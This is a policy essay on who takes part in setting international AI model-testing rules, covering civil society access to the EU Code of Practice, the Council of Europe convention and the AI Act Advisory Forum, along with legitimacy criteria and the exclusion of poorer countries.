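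Northern Ireland has a stronger form of reserve. Under the Windsor Framework of 2023, 30 of the 90 members of its Assembly, from at least two parties, can ask the British government to stop an amended EU goods rule from applying there. They must show, among other things, that the rule would have a significant and lasting effect on everyday life. Unionist members first tried this in December 2024, over the labelling of chemicals, and the government refused a month later because it found that the rule didn't meet the test. Ministers effectively make the final decision if they judge whether the conditions for a reserve are met.

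Publishing a summary of the minutes, as CETA's committee does, takes little effort and helps legislators find out who agreed to what. But the summary comes out after the meeting, and it can omit that one government asked for a weaker test. Publishing the agenda and draft decision three weeks before the meeting would be more useful.

An expiry date can make officials review a decision, but it helps legislators only if renewal needs their approval. In 2021 the European Commission accepted British data protection law as equivalent to the EU's, but only for four years. Britain was changing its law as the deadline approached, so the Commission extended the decision by six months to examine the changes, then renewed it until 2031. The deadline forced a review that officials might otherwise have postponed, but it didn't give the European Parliament a vote. Frontier testing would need a much shorter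 period than four years, because guidance written for chatbots in 2024 would already have missed many of the problems of testing agents in 2025.

Article 103 of the EEA agreement lets national parliaments approve a decision before it binds their countries. This gives them the firmest control but causes long delays. Some delay is reasonable when setting a pass mark that determines which models people may use.

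A government could avoid much of the delay by letting an urgent decision apply at once and lapse unless parliament approves it. Suppose ministers agree on a new pass mark on 1 March, and a developer releases models in April and August. The mark could cover both releases and expire on 1 September if parliament hadn't voted for it. Britain has a similar procedure for urgent regulations and used it for England's first coronavirus lockdown, which took effect on 26 March 2020. The Commons approved the rules on 4 May, after the government had already amended them. A testing law would need a rule for changes made before the vote, or ministers could avoid ever facing one by repeatedly replacing one temporary pass mark with another.

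## What is lost when civil society and most countries are left out?

Patients' groups and countries that depend on foreign models need to be heard before a rule is fixed. A parliament that dislikes what officials agreed abroad can at least pass a law, but a patients' group can't, and a country that depends on foreign models may gain little from passing one. Recent AI talks have varied widely in how open they were to outsiders. About a thousand participants could comment on Europe's Code of Practice, but the governments behind the Council of Europe's AI convention kept observers out of the drafting group.

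### What outsiders add, and what can go wrong

Outsiders may know about harms that evaluators don't test for. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) uses an OECD database to show that AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 per cent concerned digital security and robustness, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The database draws on news reports, so some of the rise reflects greater press interest, and many of the incidents probably didn't involve frontier models. Still, a privacy group or a trade union is likely to hear of such cases before a national evaluator does.

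Local knowledge can also improve a test, as it did when Canadian reviewers caught the International Network's flawed piracy prompt. A hospital workers' association might point out that an evaluator's practice network lacks the outdated scanners that real attackers use to get in.

Outsiders can also counterbalance the companies' lobbying. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates corporations, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million lobbying on EU technology rules in 2025. Officials who hear mainly from developers will learn much more about what a test costs those companies than about who suffers if it misses something.

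But inclusion can go wrong. Officials may invite comments after they have decided. Consultation takes time, and a participant may leak a dangerous test question. Well-funded groups can also appear to speak for many people. Suppose officials receive 100 comments on a plan to require outside evaluators, with 40 in favour and 60 opposed. If 45 of the opposing comments come from associations that the same five developers fund, counting each developer once reduces the opposition to 20. Neither count shows who is right, so officials would do better to answer the arguments and ask every group who funds it.

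People weighing advice from the industry's critics should also know who funds them. For example, CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany are investing up to $300 million in safe AI developed by the scientist Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit LawZero. This funding doesn't make Bengio's advice wrong.

### Buchanan and Keohane's conditions

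In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when a body such as the WTO or a network of regulators has the right to rule. By this they mean that people have a moral reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even if they would have written different ones.

They reject two simpler standards. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments don't respect their own people's rights, and a weak country can hardly afford to stay out of a body like the WTO. Global democracy demands too much, because no worldwide public or set of institutions exists to support it. They propose these conditions instead:

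- **Consent.** Democratic states that respect rights continue to agree to the institution.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It doesn't persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides something states couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals.
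- **Openness to challenge.** It gives public reasons for its decisions and enough information for outsiders to judge it, and to dispute whom it should answer to.

An institution can fall short on benefit or integrity and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

Openness matters most to outsiders, because insiders always know more about an institution. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who has good reason to be suspicious if the seller won't let a mechanic examine the car. Openness also helps people whom consent doesn't protect. In the example of the attacked hospital, voters in the developer's home country can punish their government for an expensive test, but patients abroad have no way to punish that government if the test is too weak.

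The conditions can be applied, a little loosely, to the two groups that have done most of the work on common testing.

| Condition | International Network | G7 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nine countries and the EU take part voluntarily | Seven democracies and the EU, but the US declined to support a new AI group |
| Moral acceptability | No sign of rights violations | No sign in its AI work |
| Comparative benefit | Joint exercises exposed errors in scoring | 31 organisations report voluntarily on their risk management |
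| Integrity | Carried out its joint tests; hasn't produced the shared approach to interpretation planned in 2024 | Promised closer cooperation in June; couldn't agree on a joint text in the autumn |
| Openness to challenge | Publishes methods and results, sometimes without naming the models | Publishes statements but negotiates in private |

Neither group attaches penalties to its texts, so neither fully governs anyone unless a law relies on those texts. The Network is more open, since a university in Nairobi could download its guidance and look for mistakes, but the university has no right to a reply. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure of domestic law, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes comments before deciding. The Network could do this for general guidance without revealing secret test questions.

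They accept that openness can make a deal less likely, because negotiators who know they are being watched may posture. They would allow secrecy only if the institution can justify it.

### The Code of Practice and its thousand participants

The drafting of the EU Code looked unusually inclusive. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission worked from September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews (2025)). The participants came from companies, universities and civil society, and member states' representatives and international observers were also involved (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)).

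A large meeting leaves each participant little time to speak. If 1,000 people each spoke for three minutes, a plenary would last 50 hours. If five developers met separately for an hour, each would have 12 minutes, and they could discuss one clause in detail.

In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had better access to the drafting of the EU's AI code and had weakened its rules. Civil society's input was often limited to emoji reactions on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* relays a complaint of "Potemkin participation", meaning involvement only for show. It also records Google's complaint that developers were outnumbered.

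Both complaints could be accurate. Developers can be a small minority in the plenary and still have most of the useful conversations. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Those companies would have to carry out the tests and could decline to sign, which is a defensible reason to talk to them separately but also gives them leverage over the text.

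In June 2025 the campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

The effect of the access is harder to show. The final Code normally requires outside evaluators but does not always require a full analysis of discrimination, so neither side got everything it wanted. The US government also lobbied the Commission against the Code. A public log of each change between drafts, with the reason for it and who asked for it, would have let outsiders separate these influences.

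### Standards written mainly by companies

Companies have a larger formal role in technical standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that only 9 per cent of the members of the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI come from civil society. The report also says the AI Act is the first EU law to use such standards to implement rules on fundamental rights. A standard for acceptable discrimination involves a political choice, unlike a standard for the strength of a toy's plastic, which an engineer can specify.

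The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* announces an investigation into how the Commission makes the development of these standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. The standards mostly concern high-risk systems, but governments could use the same process to develop a common test for frontier models.

Developers may also set standards among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set up the joint standards body that press reports describe, its tests could spread quickly. Those companies have the models, the staff and the records of past failures. National evaluators with small budgets might adopt the tests because they have no better ones.

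Critics fear that safety measures proposed by leading AI companies would protect those companies from competition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that companies could work together on safety. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the request a red flag and accused "a few companies in Silicon Valley" of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". He wanted a process with more kinds of participants (CityNews). France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that calls to slow down came from the leading companies and would keep them in first place.

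Gomez and Lescure have interests of their own, since Cohere and French developers are trying to catch up. Their suspicion suggests that a committee of leading developers would also need some members who don't gain from expensive tests and some who don't gain from cheap ones, though it doesn't prove that the leaders' safety concerns are insincere.

### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

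The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, provides the clearest case of governments excluding civil society. From 2019 to 2021, civil society groups attended meetings of an expert committee on AI and helped prepare the outline of a convention. In September 2022, a new committee gave the drafting to a group made up only of potential parties, meaning the EU and the states that might join the convention.

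Six observers, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, protested in a letter and asked to join the group or at least to watch. At a meeting in January 2023, four member states supported letting them observe more closely, but the committee kept its decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). The observers could still propose text at a full meeting before each drafting session. Within days of the session, they would receive the new draft with reasons for the changes and could comment again.

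Observers had more access to the Council of Europe's talks on its AI convention than most testing talks offer, and the chair argued that this kept the process inclusive. But they couldn't see which government had opposed a proposal of theirs, or answer the objection while the drafters were still deciding. CAIDP, which had asked for a seat, complains in *The CoE Convention on AI* that countries outside the Council of Europe sat in the drafting group while civil society did not.

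The reasons for the decision are disputed. The committee's report refers to long-established practice among governments. A Euractiv article quoted in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the British civil liberties group Statewatch, said the United States had asked for the exclusion so that countries' positions wouldn't become public. Some positions became public anyway, because Statewatch published an early draft with several member states' comments. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) points to two precedents. Governments negotiated the 2001 cybercrime convention largely in private, but civil society helped shape the more recent update of the Council's privacy convention.

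In July 2023 eleven organisations wrote again, opposing a blanket exemption for defence or national security and calling for public impact assessments for risky systems and independent oversight (EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023)). Around the same time, the United States was pressing to let governments choose whether the convention would bind private companies. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), which relied partly on an anonymous source, reported that the committee's staff had gone along with this in order to attract as many countries as possible.

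The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence and doesn't require states to apply it to national security. It also lets each state choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or address them by other means. These were the points on which civil society observers most wanted a different result. Seats in the drafting group might not have changed the outcome, because the Council's founding statute already excludes defence, and the governments that wanted flexibility on companies would still have wanted it with observers present. The main effect of leaving the observers out was that those governments didn't have to defend their positions in front of them.

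The committee kept its method for assessing AI's risks to human rights separate from the convention. The method is non-binding, and the committee planned to consult on it more widely than on the convention. Governments may well do the same with frontier testing, by inviting comments on technical guidance but deciding without outside input what a model must do to pass.

### The AI Act Advisory Forum

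The EU AI Act gives civil society a permanent place on an Advisory Forum, but the Forum started late and can only advise the Commission and the AI Board.

Applications to join the Forum closed in September 2025. Seven months later, civil society groups complained to the AI Office that they still had no results and had been told too little about the process (European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), 2026). The Forum first met on 19 June 2026 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), 2026). By then it had missed the work on the guidelines for high-risk systems and on the package of amendments to the AI Act.

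The European Commission chose 174 members for the EU AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 of them, about a fifth, as representatives of organisations registered as non-profits. The share that defends the public interest may be smaller, since trade associations can also register as non-profits, although some academic members may take similar positions. If these 174 members voted by simple majority, the non-profits would need 52 others to reach the required 88 votes. The Forum also has five permanent seats, three of which belong to European standards bodies (European Commission, *AI Advisory Forum*).

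The Forum made some progress at its second meeting, on 16 November. Uuk reports that members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. One co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views, and the other, Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. Non-commercial members therefore hold half of the leadership, far more than their share of the seats. The AI Office briefed the Forum on enforcement, and members discussed whether to work on AI agents.

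The Forum is too new for anyone to tell whether its advice matters. ECNL, which has a representative on the Forum, worries that the Commission will treat it as "box-ticking". A simple check would be whether the Commission publishes a reply when it rejects the Forum's advice, for example on how to test agents.

### What scientists and NGOs asked for in 2026

People excluded from making the rules can still write open letters. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious safety incidents. They considered voluntary commitments insufficient and wanted developers to isolate frontier models from outside networks at first, under independent supervision (the Hungarian news site Infostart). The AI researcher Yann LeCun didn't sign. He thought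 the recent incidents were mainly a sign of engineering mistakes, not of a threat to humanity's survival. His objection challenges the scientists' reason for the proposal more than the proposal itself, because a register would also help engineers learn from mistakes.

In a November letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to enforce the Code and support Canada's proposed stability board (Uuk).

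Anyone can publish an open letter quickly and without an invitation. But the writers choose who signs, and governments have no duty to answer. A famous scientist's warning also reaches ministers more easily than a clinic's account of an AI system that failed its patients.

### Countries with no evaluator

The International Network's members cover 35 countries, counting each of the 27 EU states once. The United Nations has 193 members, so 158 countries have no representative in the Network. Kenya is the only African member, and the Network has no members from Latin America. China, India and Brazil are not members.

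A test designed without these countries may miss risks to them. Safeguards that work in English may fail in a language that no evaluator has tried, and a hacking test built on modern networks may reveal little about a model's ability to attack older equipment. Zeng and colleagues argue that differences in countries' capacity and priorities already obstruct cooperation, and they want a framework centred on the UN.

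Their own report shows how hard it is to speak for the world. Its contributors include the Arab ICT Organization, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and a Brazilian university, but most come from Chinese institutions, among them Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The pool of experts is also small. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-leads the programme behind the report and chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU.

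The UN has partly addressed this exclusion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises research in a yearly report. The dialogue is open to all governments, and civil society and companies also take part. The Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

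A health ministry with no evaluator could use the panel's report to learn which tests scientists trust. The report wouldn't show whether a model released last week can hack into its hospitals' computers, because the panel doesn't test models and has no right of access to them. The ministry can complain about this in the dialogue, but it can't negotiate binding rules there. In practice, it would help more to give the ministry's staff a place in a joint exercise, with their travel and computing paid for, or to give the ministry a formal way to ask the Network to test a model in a particular language.

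### Does a seat change the rules?

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards that serve as a benchmark under WTO rules, is an example of wider membership. The UN's food and health agencies founded it in 1963, and nearly every country belongs. More than 200 observer organisations may attend, submit papers and speak, but not vote. Since 2003 a trust fund has helped poorer countries take part.

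| Body | Who may take part | What outsiders can do | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code drafting | About 1,000 participants | Comment on drafts | Disputed; no public record of who caused each change |
| Council of Europe convention | Potential parties draft; observers attend full meetings | Propose text before and after drafting | Observers' main demands failed |
| AI Act Advisory Forum | 174 selected and five permanent members | Advise | Too early to tell |
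| Codex | Nearly all countries; over 200 observers | Observers speak; all member countries can vote | Countries' votes have decided disputed standards |

In 2012 Codex members voted 69 to 67 to adopt residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States wanted the limits, while the EU, China and consumer groups opposed them. The consumer groups lost, but they had been able to make their case, and a small country's vote counted as much as that of the United States. Most small countries have no vote in the International Network or the G7.

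Opening Codex meetings to outsiders has often brought in more companies than critics. In 1993 the National Food Alliance, a British campaign group, examined two years of meetings and counted more than 600 industry representatives and 26 from public interest groups. The count doesn't show whether the attendees changed any standards.

Research on other regulators suggests that the effect of consultation depends on who comments and what they contribute. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2006 that US agencies tended to change low-profile rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but saw little sign that other commenters had similar influence. Kevin Young's 2012 study of the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, found that banks had plenty of access but often failed to get the rules they wanted. A 2018 study by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues surveyed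 more than 400 NGOs and concluded that those supplying useful information had more influence on international organisations, though it measured influence largely through the NGOs' own reports.

These findings suggest that, in frontier testing, a seat will do little for a group that can't examine a model. Evaluators could give selected outsiders supervised access to the test records, pay for their time and require a written answer to each serious criticism. A consumer group that found a grading error this way could show officials the failed answers. Officials would find those harder to ignore than a general demand for safer AI.
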